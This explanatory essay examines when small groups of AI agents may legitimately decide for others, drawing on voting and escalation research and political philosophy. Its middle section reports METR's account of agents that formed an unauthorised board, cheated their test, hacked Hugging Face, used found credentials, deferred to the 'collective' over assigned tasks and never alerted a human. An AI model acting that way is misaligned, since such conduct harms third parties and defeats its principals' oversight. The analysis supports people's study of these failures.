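# When a few AI agents decide for many: legitimacy, quorums and escalation to humans

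## What does it mean for a few AI agents to decide for many?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps and acts through tools, usually on someone's behalf. Most agents in use in 2026 pair a large language model, which writes the plans and commands, with ordinary software that carries out the commands and returns the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers a question and stops. For example, an agent can cancel an order, see that the supplier has objected, and respond.

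About ten thousand OpenAI agents working in parallel produced a formally verified proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites among the gains from adding agents. The choices agents make while working on a proof don't affect people outside the group, since anyone can check the result and a failed attempt wastes computing time. But groups of agents can also make decisions that affect outsiders, such as setting a price, shortlisting job applicants or allocating a stock of medicine. Often only some of the agents take part, and most of the people affected hear nothing beforehand.

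### The parties to a decision

"Agent" has two older meanings, and both apply to AI agents. Computer scientists have long used the word for anything that acts effectively towards a goal. In law and economics, as *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) points out, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the usual arrangement, according to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), a human principal supplies goals and oversight without directing each action, and the agent's authority ultimately derives from that principal. On this account, authority comes from the relationship and not from the software, so two copies of the same program can have different permissions if one hospital lets its copy place orders and another does not.

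Principals are rarely the only people with something at stake. An affected party is anyone whose interests a decision significantly affects, whether or not an agent represents them. If a landlord uses an agent to choose a heating contract, the tenants are affected parties, even though the agent works for the landlord and may have no information about them.

Among the agents, the population is all those that share a setting and could have taken part in a decision. The deciding subset is those that settle it, for the rest of the population or for affected parties. Often an agent is outside the deciding subset only because it was busy or offline, or because nobody had connected it to the right channel.

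A decision is consequential if it can seriously harm affected parties or if it is hard to undo. Even a small decision can be hard to undo. Reid and colleagues observe that once an agent's action crosses from one organisation into another, the first organisation can no longer reverse it alone, and any remedy takes as long as people or legal processes need.

Escalation means handing a decision to a human with the authority to make it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation sends the decision to a higher authority and suspends the agent's work until that authority responds. The suspension matters because an agent that sends a message and carries on is still making the decision itself. The design also allows the higher authority to be another agent with wider permissions. Handing the decision to that agent may be sensible, but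 it is not escalation in the strict sense, since no person has yet decided anything.

Legitimacy, finally, is a decision-maker's right to decide for others, which philosophers explain in several competing ways. It is easy to confuse with being correct. An invented story in Ko and Jin's *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026) shows the difference. Five networked objects around a fourteen-year-old boy, including his school desk, bed and phone, notice missed meals, late nights and a drop in messages. They vote 4 to 1 to escalate and alert his parents. In one version, other children are bullying him and he is depressed. In another, he has taken up a computer game with friends. The observations, votes and message are the same in both versions, but the conclusion is correct only in the first. If the objects had a right to report on him, it did not come from the outcome.

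### By vote, by coordinator, by convention

A subset can decide by formal vote, under a rule set in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common rules, in which an option wins with more than half the votes or a decision stands once at least *k* of *n* agents agree. The second rule is designed so that up to *n* − *k* agents can fail or disagree without blocking the group. With a threshold of six out of ten, for example, four can be missing. Under this approach, an absent agent is a fault for the system to tolerate, regardless of whether its principal had something to say.

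Some designs require consensus, which may not make decisions safer for absent agents. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) defines consensus as no agent disagreeing with a proposal or, preferably, every agent explicitly agreeing. Under the weaker definition, an agent that never received the proposal counts the same as one that approved it.

Votes can also be final, as in the procedure that *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes for a decentralised autonomous organisation (one that runs on rules written in software). For each proposal, the system identifies the groups with a stake in it and generates an AI agent to represent each group. The agents score the proposal against weighted criteria, and in the last stage of the plan the combined score becomes the organisation's decision, with no human oversight. The procedure is explicit and leaves a record, but it does not require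 anyone to ask a group's members whether their agent has their interests right.

In the second route, the other agents follow a coordinator. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 research systems and found that most either gave a single agent the final say or used a simple plurality vote. The single-agent design was the most common, and its designers called the deciding agent a "leader", "judge", "planner" or "commander". The other agents may offer advice and do most of the work, but the coordinator is the only member of the deciding subset.

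An agent can become a coordinator without being appointed. In the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one agent began assigning tasks to others, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Milder versions appear in laboratory tasks. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports that the most active tenth of agents accounted for 21% of the coordination effort in groups of 32 and 29% in groups of 512, which is uneven but well short of control by one agent. A leader that emerges this way may not be a good one. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that each hold part of the information, counted an agent as a leader if it received more than one and a half times the average number of messages. On the hardest tasks, runs with such a leader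 never succeeded, while a third of the runs without one did. The leaders may not have caused the failures, since a struggling group might also send more messages to one member. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent is competent because others follow it.

A convention is harder to see, because it settles a matter without any moment of decision. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. The program paired agents at random, each picked a name from a list of ten, and both gained points if the names matched. Agents remembered only their own last five rounds and were not told that a wider population existed. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one name by about the fifteenth round. The populations also favoured particular names, even with models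 whose agents had shown no preference when tested alone, so a person could inspect every agent beforehand and find no sign of what the group would settle on.

In such a case, there is sometimes no meaningful deciding subset, and chance in the early rounds determines the outcome. But a minority can also decide. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival name, whatever the others did, and once there were enough of them, the entire population switched. Minegishi and colleagues found that a minority can prevail even without agents that behave this way. They mixed eight agents each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model. In all seven model families they tried, the population most often ended up using the strongest model's label. With Google's Gemma 4 models, this happened in 78%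 of trials, compared with the third expected by chance. They attribute this to a larger model responding more strongly to whatever label is in the majority in its memory, so it keeps repeating its own while the others drift. When they mixed models of similar size from different families, no model clearly dominated.

AI agents can converge on the same choice without being rewarded for matching. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), Giordano De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again, without telling it to agree. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, still converged in groups of a thousand, the largest size the researchers tried. Groups running on Llama 3 70B stopped reaching agreement at around thirty agents.

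These experiments used arbitrary names and options, so nobody lost anything when one of them won, but customers do lose when agents settle on higher prices. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) points to simulated markets in which pricing agents arrived at prices above the competitive level with no agreement between the firms. Each firm had authorised its agent to set a price, but no one had authorised the level that the agents reached together. A customer who objects to that level has no vote to challenge and no coordinator to complain to.

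In practice, the routes mix. A coordinator may choose which options go to a vote, and a habit that spread months earlier may determine which response the voters consider normal.

### Out of reach and out of time

Human bodies also decide for people who are not in the room. Parliaments do it daily. Two facts make the case of agents harder.

When a few agents decide for many, most affected parties cannot take part before the decision takes effect. Some have no agent, some are asleep, and others do not know that they are affected. Often nobody has a list of who they are. Baronchelli expects most dealings between agents to happen without a person seeing them, so that "what reaches us is the outcome."

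The other is speed. According to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, researchers long believed that people read silently at about 300 words a minute. Even at that rate, a person reads only 150 words, about a paragraph, in half a minute. A group of agents can exchange proposals, vote and send the order in that time, before the person has read about the alternatives or assessed the evidence. The delay is even longer if a doctor must first be woken and find the right password. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight relying on escalation at a human pace becomes saturated when agents act at machine speed, and that a failure can spread before anyone can intervene.

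Deciding quickly or deciding for absent people would be manageable alone. A slow body that decides for absent people can publish its plans and wait for objections, and a fast system whose choices affect only its own principal acts for someone who accepted the risk. When agents decide quickly for absent people, those people have no time to object, and the principals have no time to object for them. Making the agents wait would allow time for objections, but delay can also harm people. In another version of Ko and Jin's story, the objects split two against two with one abstention, and for days nobody tells the parents of a boy who is struggling.

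### An invented case: the antibiotic reserve

Suppose sixty hospitals share a reserve of antibiotics, which they manage through sixty AI agents, one per hospital. Twelve small clinics also depend on the reserve but have no agent. At 2 a.m. a warning arrives that the stock is contaminated. Nine agents respond within 30 seconds, seven of them running on the same model, and they vote 7 to 2 to destroy the stock rather than quarantine it. They could have reversed a quarantine without harm for four hours, and the human on call usually answers in 25 minutes.

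As far as the evidence shows, hospitals do not yet run their supplies this way. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents to one another, except in coding tools that hand subtasks to helper agents. But each part of the example is ordinary: a shared resource, a night-time alarm, a popular model, and a few members too small to have an agent.

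The principals are the sixty hospitals. The affected parties include their patients, the twelve clinics and the clinics' patients. The population is sixty agents and the deciding subset is nine, or 15%. The seven agents whose votes carried the decision are fewer than one in eight. The decision is consequential on both counts, because nobody can restore destroyed stock and a clinic without antibiotics may have to turn away someone with a serious infection. It might also be correct, because if the contamination is real, the drugs could have injured people, and destroying them removes that danger for good.

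The timing is less favourable to them. The vote was over within half a minute of the warning, while a human would normally have answered about 25 minutes after it, at 2:25. Quarantine would have been reversible until 6 a.m.

The agents here used a formal vote, which makes this case easier to examine than many real ones. One agent could instead have announced that it was handling the alarm and told the others to release their stock for destruction. Or, over months of false and true alarms, the agents could have developed a habit of destroying whatever a warning listed, and the log for that night would contain no proposal.

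The nine agents had their hospitals' permission to help manage the reserve, but nine such permissions may not add up to a right to dispose of what sixty hospitals own. It is also unclear for whom they decided, since the other fifty-one hospitals had agents that said nothing and the clinics had no agent. Another question is how many votes such a decision should need, and a seventh vote may add nothing to the sixth when most of the voters are copies of one model. Ko and Jin suggest that the number required might rise with the stakes and with the difficulty of reversing the result, but they leave the number open. The last question is when the agents must call the on-call human. They cannot call about every delivery because, as Ko and Jin note, a group that escalates everything is little more than a dashboard.

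## What have groups of agents done when they decided among themselves?

The antibiotic reserve case is invented, but in July 2026 a large group of real agents spent about five days making decisions together that nobody had authorised. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a detailed investigation of them the following month.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed that other agents were using the same internal system and that they could leave notes for each other there. On the evening of July 8, one of them posted a request for help, and within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages.

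By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, most of them to learn how OpenAI would score their test. They had quickly found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed that a checker would read their work records and reject any answer reached by an improper method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such checker, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

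OpenAI was the agents' principal here, and Hugging Face and its users were affected parties. None of them had any say.

### What the investigators could see

METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had turned out to hold only a minority of the activity related to the attack. To check how complete the larger set was, they drew 100 messages at random and searched for the agent behind each. They identified a likely sender for 99, and they estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

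There was too much material for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. Agents running on the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account, although METR states that the company removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied computing credits worth about $400,000.

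The totals are therefore more reliable than the explanations of motive. Individual episodes, many of which the AI analyst selected, show that agents sometimes decided in a certain way, but not how often.

### How the attack gathered its members

METR describes no vote on whether to attack Hugging Face. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to obtain data from the company's servers. A second repeated the result and posted it. A third dropped its own project, raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work, and hundreds of others then switched to it. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. The higher figure covers the 533 agents that were active in the peak period and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Some of them may have helped only briefly.

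Coordinators influenced the group, but none controlled it. The most prominent called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace part of the name that OpenAI withheld). The agent that founded the board handed over its notes to PHASEONE[big] because they had the same test task and PHASEONE[big] had a much larger computing budget left. When active, PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was nearer 20% on July 9 and had dropped to about 5% by July 11, when other agents were directing the attack. Recipients also delegated in turn, and nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Removing it might still not have prevented the attack.

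Most agents that joined seem to have done so without orders. The AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tagged their apparent reasons, allowing several for each. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these tags closely. But in many transcripts, the agent acknowledges that the attack was outside its task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

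That agent took what others did as permission. Agents can also copy one another's cheating, so the 480 or more from this group that joined the attack hardly made 480 separate judgements that it was justified.

The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found an unauthorised message board and stayed on it for hours. Tens of thousands of other agents ran in the same experiments. About 95% of the attackers ran on a single research model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent and did not intend for production. An ordinary group of agents with feasible tasks might behave quite differently.

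### Rules for sharing, and whom they protected

The agents did develop procedures for smaller decisions. They called the agent responsible for a shared file or project its "owner". They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone for now, STOP to call off an action, and VETO to block a proposed one. METR counted about 3,800 coordination messages from the week of the attack, including plans and assignments as well as these signals.

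Nothing forced agents to comply with a HOLD. One agent complained that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD. Another observed that many agents were violating a hold but decided to comply anyway. A third had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service. It noted that no HOLD covered them and that the board had not prohibited their use, and apparently concluded that it was free to test what they gave access to. The rightful owner of the credentials was not on the board and could not have posted a HOLD.

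Identity was a problem too, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published a key with its name, so readers could check that later messages came from whoever had first claimed that name. By the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. Even a valid signature could prove only that the sender was the same as before, not that it was entitled to give the instruction.

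The most careful decision in METR's account concerned a missing file. A small team of agents, who called each other by letters, had a rule that only one agent could write to a shared location. The file there belonged to B. It disappeared, and B did not answer. D had a copy but first considered whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It decided to follow the precedent of C, which had once waited for a time and then stepped in. D announced a countdown, received no veto and put the copy in place. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

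D mostly followed steps that members of a human committee would recognise. It gave notice, looked for a precedent and left time for objections, and the agent it had displaced approved afterwards. But the file was part of a scheme to cheat the test, and D consulted only agents involved in it. OpenAI, which owned the system and had set the test, had the best reason to object. Following a fair procedure among themselves did not give the agents the right to cheat OpenAI's test.

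D's countdown is a veto window, a period after which a proposal takes effect if nobody has objected. Human assemblies use a similar device called the silence procedure. Another agent on the board allowed a veto window of about 40 seconds for a proposal with higher stakes. Nobody replied, which the investigators think was predictable, and the agent noted that there had been no veto and went ahead. The note was accurate, but the agent had no reason to believe that any of the others had read the proposal, so it had learned nothing about what they thought. A window that short would also exclude humans altogether, as the half-minute vote on the antibiotics did.

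In a third episode, the objection came in time. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered sending a polite request to a researcher who controlled a private dataset. Unsure whether this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access to something), it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact, and the first agent dropped the idea.

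The veto was made under the name 38148C, which matches the agent whose discovery had set off the attack. The group could therefore stop an action on ethical grounds, and one of its most active members was willing to do so. The veto stopped an email to a researcher, but METR reports no comparable request for consent to the attack itself.

One agent judged that what another was doing with Hugging Face was malicious and declined to take part. A different agent refrained from deleting or restarting the company's machines but kept using the access it had obtained. Both limited only their own conduct. To stop the others, an agent would have had to post an objection that they respected. The investigators found that ethical concerns rarely made a material difference to what agents did during the incident.

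### Why no person heard about it

Any of these agents could also have told a human. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that tried to alert someone to the hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. The search returned ten passages, and the investigators judged three to six of them to be real examples. Even six would be fewer than one transcript in 200. None of the agents alerted anyone.

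The agents' reasoning in these few cases was brief. One agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and concluded that this was not its task. Others saw no way to report. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user," and did not look for another way. An instruction to escalate would have been of limited use to an agent that knew of no one it could contact.

Some agents instead turned to the board as a reasonable authority. One saw a private key in a log and asked the board for urgent containment. No human received the message, and many of the agents that could read it were taking part in the activity that had probably exposed the key.

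The board's authority extended to its members' own tasks. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to run experiments likely to make them fail the test. One agent promised to do so, reasoning, "We should obey collective," but later tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the results would save hundreds, and it appears to have given in. OpenAI had assigned each of these agents its own task and had given no other agent the power to cancel that task.

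A researcher told the investigators that some training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents, so they may have taken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the agents deferred to the board out of trained habit and would have done so just as readily whatever the requests were.

### When agents get a constitution

The agents on the message board had to invent their rules as they went along. In other studies, researchers give agents a system of government at the start and observe how they use it.

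In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. They ran five versions of the town, four with a single model each and one with a mixture of models. At a town hall, agents could propose changes to the town, such as adding a law, moving resources or removing an agent. A proposal took effect if it received 70% of the votes. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal needed six more votes.

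In the town that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. By the second day, they had ratified every proposal submitted. Over the whole run, they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. All ten agents survived, and none committed theft, assault or arson.

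The town's high approval rate may mean that its agents were contented or that they were uncritical. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, although they think the number of votes suggests active engagement. The agents had instructions to weigh the pros and cons of proposals and not simply vote for everything, and one agent's job was to provoke productive conflict.

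The counting rule may account for some of the agreement. A proposal passed automatically once it had enough support, and the 58 proposals received 332 votes, an average of fewer than six each. Even counting the proposer, about three of the ten agents on average expressed no view on each proposal. They may have agreed, or they may have meant to object but not reached the town hall before the proposal passed.

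It is also unclear whether the 70% means 70% of all agents, as specified in the town's constitution, or of those present at the town hall, as in the description of the platform. Under the constitution's rule, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If only those present count, four out of five agents in the room could bind all ten, unless a quorum (the minimum participation required for a decision to count) prevented it.

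High approval did not coincide with good results in the other towns. The agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast passed a few proposals by large margins, but all the agents were dead within four days, after a wave of violence. In the Gemini 3 Flash town, approval stayed in the range the researchers consider healthy, but crimes rose throughout the run. Agents in the mixed town voted the most and agreed the least, and three of them survived. The Claude town was peaceful but had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits, claiming to have none when the records showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues give figures for one run of each town. They report that repeated runs followed the same broad pattern, but this is weak evidence for comparing models.

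Every agent living under the town's laws had a vote on them, and no one outside the town could be harmed. The experiment can therefore test whether agents will make rules for themselves and accept them. It provides little evidence about a group like the one on the message board, where the people who bore the burden had no vote.

### When the law removes a voter

A vote is a harder test of consent when one voter could lose everything. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery for up to twelve rounds, and each needed seven units of fish per round. The fish left in the lake doubled after every round, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the agents could take 50 units a round, more than the 35 they needed, and the remaining 50 would grow back to 100. In the harshest version, capacity fell to 56, so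 the lake could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents.

Between catches, the agents discussed rules and wrote them as short computer programs. The system tested each program and showed voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approved the program, it became law and ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

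Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, and compared groups that could legislate with groups that could only talk. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact from 52.5% to 75%. The evidence for this gain is modest. If legislating made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made. Under fatal scarcity, self-government gave no meaningful advantage, as one community in 40 survived intact with it and none did without it.

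Rehm counts a community as "intact" if it reaches the last round and nobody has starved, even if the others have voted a member out. A group can therefore succeed by this measure by expelling someone, which is the kind of decision whose legitimacy is most open to dispute.

In the main runs, about one proposal in six would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed. To find out why, Rehm took a single law and changed when the expulsion would happen. The law passed 8% of the time when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the expulsion was set for a future round and the preview therefore showed no effects. Giving voters the law's full program did not close the gap, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words.

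If approval depends this heavily on how the ballot presents the consequences, a majority in favour is weak evidence that the voters accept what the law will do. There can, however, be a good reason to prefer a general rule to one aimed at a named individual, and many legal systems are wary of laws that single out one person. The agents also voted differently when the law would affect them. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named the bill's author.

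Letting one agent enact laws without a vote did not clearly help. When Rehm tried this under fatal scarcity, 15% of communities survived intact, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. A shared reserve of 100 units raised the figure to 27.5%. With the reserve, agents hardly ever proposed expulsions, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. The extra resources in those runs largely removed the need to decide whom to expel.

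### A design with people in it

Neither experiment gave humans any part in the agents' decisions. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system that does, for agents with different owners. The agents make the rules, conventional software carries them out, and people judge misconduct and disputes.

Under this design, a proposal needs at least five sponsors, and a vote is valid only if 60% of the agents take part. Every agent has one vote, whatever its wealth or reputation, and ranks all the options. The winner is the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. Software then checks the result against a constitution that only humans can amend. Each agent has a registered human owner, who bears the penalties if the agent misbehaves. A panel of at least five people can freeze operations, change the constitution and order sanctions.

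The message board lacked nearly all of this. Its members had no authority to take part, outsiders did not know who they were, and the board had no way to escalate to a person. But Ruan and Zhang give votes only to agents, so anyone without an agent, like the twelve clinics, would still have no say. Ordinary rules also take effect without the human panel's prior approval. The panel can step in if it notices a problem, but that may be too late if the rule permits something irreversible.

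Ruan and Zhang have no results yet from the full system. Their experiments are in progress, and they describe all their claims as hypotheses. A pilot with five agents showed only that the set-up was workable. The main experiment will use 200 agents and replace the human panel with a program that follows fixed rules, so it cannot show whether real people would respond in time or judge well. It will measure participation, and Ruan and Zhang predict that more than half of the eligible agents will take part in making rules. A turnout of 55% would fit that prediction but still fall short of the quorum.

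## What gives anyone the right to decide for others?

A group of agents can follow careful rules and still have no right to decide, as the OpenAI agents did when they restored a missing file for a cheating scheme. Suppose the nine agents that voted on the antibiotics have judged contamination warnings correctly 99% of the time, a better record than any pharmacist's, but no hospital, clinic or regulator ever authorised them to dispose of stock. If they vote to destroy the antibiotics, does their accuracy give them the right to do so?

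### Accepted, lawful, just or correct

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, by Buchanan and Keohane, distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense, which other writers call descriptive, if people widely believe that it has that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber traced this belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legal rules, and thought it made a social order more stable than self-interest could.

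People's belief that someone has the right to decide for them is poor evidence that the right exists. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) point out in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that the public regarded Enron and Volkswagen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect more such mistakes with automated systems, because owners often keep the workings secret and people stop questioning what they use every day.

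People can also become more accepting of a decision process without gaining any influence over it. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, asked 181 online workers to vote on proposals about work, such as a large rise in the minimum wage, and then showed every participant decisions that went against their stated preferences. Before seeing these decisions, some participants explored a display of other people's views, with recordings of the experiences behind them. They rated the process as more legitimate than the others did, although they had already voted and the display gave them no further say. A tool like this may help people accept a fair decision that goes against them. It might also calm people affected by an unauthorised decision if agents used it afterwards, but it would not give the agents any more right to decide.

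Law doesn't settle who has the right to decide either. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to rule, but preventing murder was a strong enough reason to let it enforce that law. An act can therefore be permissible even if the person who does it has no right to decide. If contaminated drugs are about to reach patients, anyone who can stop the delivery, including an agent without authority, may have good reason to do so. That reason applies only to stopping that delivery and gives the agent no lasting power over the reserve.

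Legitimacy also differs from justice. The philosopher John Rawls held that a legitimate institution can be unjust, because legitimacy demands less. For Philip Pettit, a state is just if the order it imposes keeps citizens free from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so it can be either without being the other. A decision-maker with the right to decide can also get the answer wrong, as juries sometimes do even in properly conducted trials.

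### From competence to authority

The argument for letting the nine agents decide has three premises:

1. Some answers to the question are better than others.
2. The agents find the better answer more reliably than the people who would otherwise decide.
3. Whoever decides more reliably may decide for the others.

Few people reject the first premise outright. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. But the premise covers less of the antibiotic case than it seems to. There is a right answer about whether the stock is contaminated, but whether to destroy it on a moderate suspicion depends on how to weigh patients whom a bad drug might injure against patients who might get no drug. Stone and Mittelstadt describe a similar difficulty with programs that predict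 reoffending, because reasonable people disagree about which kind of error a court should try harder to avoid. A record of 99% can cover only the part of the decision that somebody could check.

The second premise requires a closer look at that figure. If only one warning in a hundred is real, a program that dismisses every warning is right 99% of the time and misses every contaminated batch. The agents may also make better decisions than a tired pharmacist working alone, but the pharmacist could read their assessment before deciding. To justify handing over the decision, the agents would have to do better than a person who has their advice, after accounting for any harm caused by the 25-minute wait. For the antibiotics, quarantine makes that wait nearly harmless.

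In other settings the agents might pass this test, and the argument then depends on the third premise. Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than the patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine someone with an excellent investment record whose friend spends impulsively. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take it over.

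The economist Bryan Caplan was not persuaded. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), part of an online debate with Estlund, he wrote that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of experts would. So rejecting the third premise does not by itself favour voting or humans. Something other than competence must give a decision-maker the right to decide, and philosophers disagree about what.

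### Consent

The most familiar answer is consent. People are free to run their own lives, and others may decide for them only if they agree. John Locke built a theory of government on this idea in the seventeenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modern version by John Simmons, who separates two questions that the argument from competence treats as one. In his view, states in general are justified if having one is morally better than having none, but a particular state has the right to rule a particular person only with that person's actual consent.

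The nine agents fail this test, and would still fail it with a better record. Their accuracy could show that it is good to have agents watch the reserve, but not that these agents have the right to destroy what belongs to sixty hospitals.

Consent is a difficult basis for political authority because hardly anyone has given it to the government they live under. David Hume objected that almost all states began in violence. Locke had allowed that people could consent tacitly by enjoying the benefits of the state. Estlund replies that consent is required so that people can choose whether to be under an authority, and nobody can make that choice without realising it. A strict consent theorist must therefore conclude that most governments lack authority over most of their citizens.

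Automation makes valid consent even rarer. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, consent has to be informed and voluntary, but people often don't know that a system is judging them. They may also have no reasonable alternative, because there is only one provider or every provider uses similar software. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they never freely accepted. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best make low-risk systems legitimate. For example, a contract in which each of the twelve clinics accepted whatever the agents decide would mean little if the clinics had no other reserve to join.

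### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends the service conception, under which competent agents can more easily have authority. This theory justifies authority by what the authority does for the people under it. Its main principle, the normal justification thesis (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), is that one party normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first's directives as binding than by following those reasons directly. Such a directive replaces some of the person's own reasons. For example, a hospital that accepts a good laboratory's instruction not to use a batch does not then weigh for itself whether to use it.

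Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. People have reason to choose their own husband or wife even if an expert would choose better, but they rarely have the same reason to judge for themselves whether a drug is safe.

Under this thesis, if the nine agents announce that a batch is contaminated, and the hospitals would do better by complying than by judging for themselves, the announcement can bind the hospitals even though nobody appointed the agents. But the agents have authority only on questions they judge reliably, which may not include how the clinics should share what is left. The thesis also covers only when people should follow a directive. If the agents destroy the stock themselves, they give nobody a directive to follow, so they need some further justification for acting on other people's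 property.

Many critics, as Raz recognises, think political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and that the service conception overlooks it. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. In a democracy, the people who make the rules are not sharply divided from the people who must follow them. With the nine agents the division is very sharp, because they never need antibiotics themselves.

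### Estlund's reasonable doubters

Estlund looks for a justification of authority that people can accept without first agreeing on who the experts are. On his view, nobody has authority over others unless the justification for that authority is acceptable to every qualified point of view. The word "qualified" excludes people whose objections carry no moral weight, such as those who believe that their race has a right to rule, but not everyone who is mistaken. Estlund argues that even if the pope knows God's will directly, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In Cato Unbound (2006), he applied the same reasoning to a proposal to give economists or college graduates more votes. He argued that the proposal fails because some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups know best.

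A clinic could also reasonably doubt the agents' record, perhaps because the company that sells the agents compiled it or because most of the cases involved other drugs. If an independent laboratory retested every past case and published the results, the doubt would be harder to defend, and Estlund's requirement might then allow the agents some authority over the narrow question of contamination.

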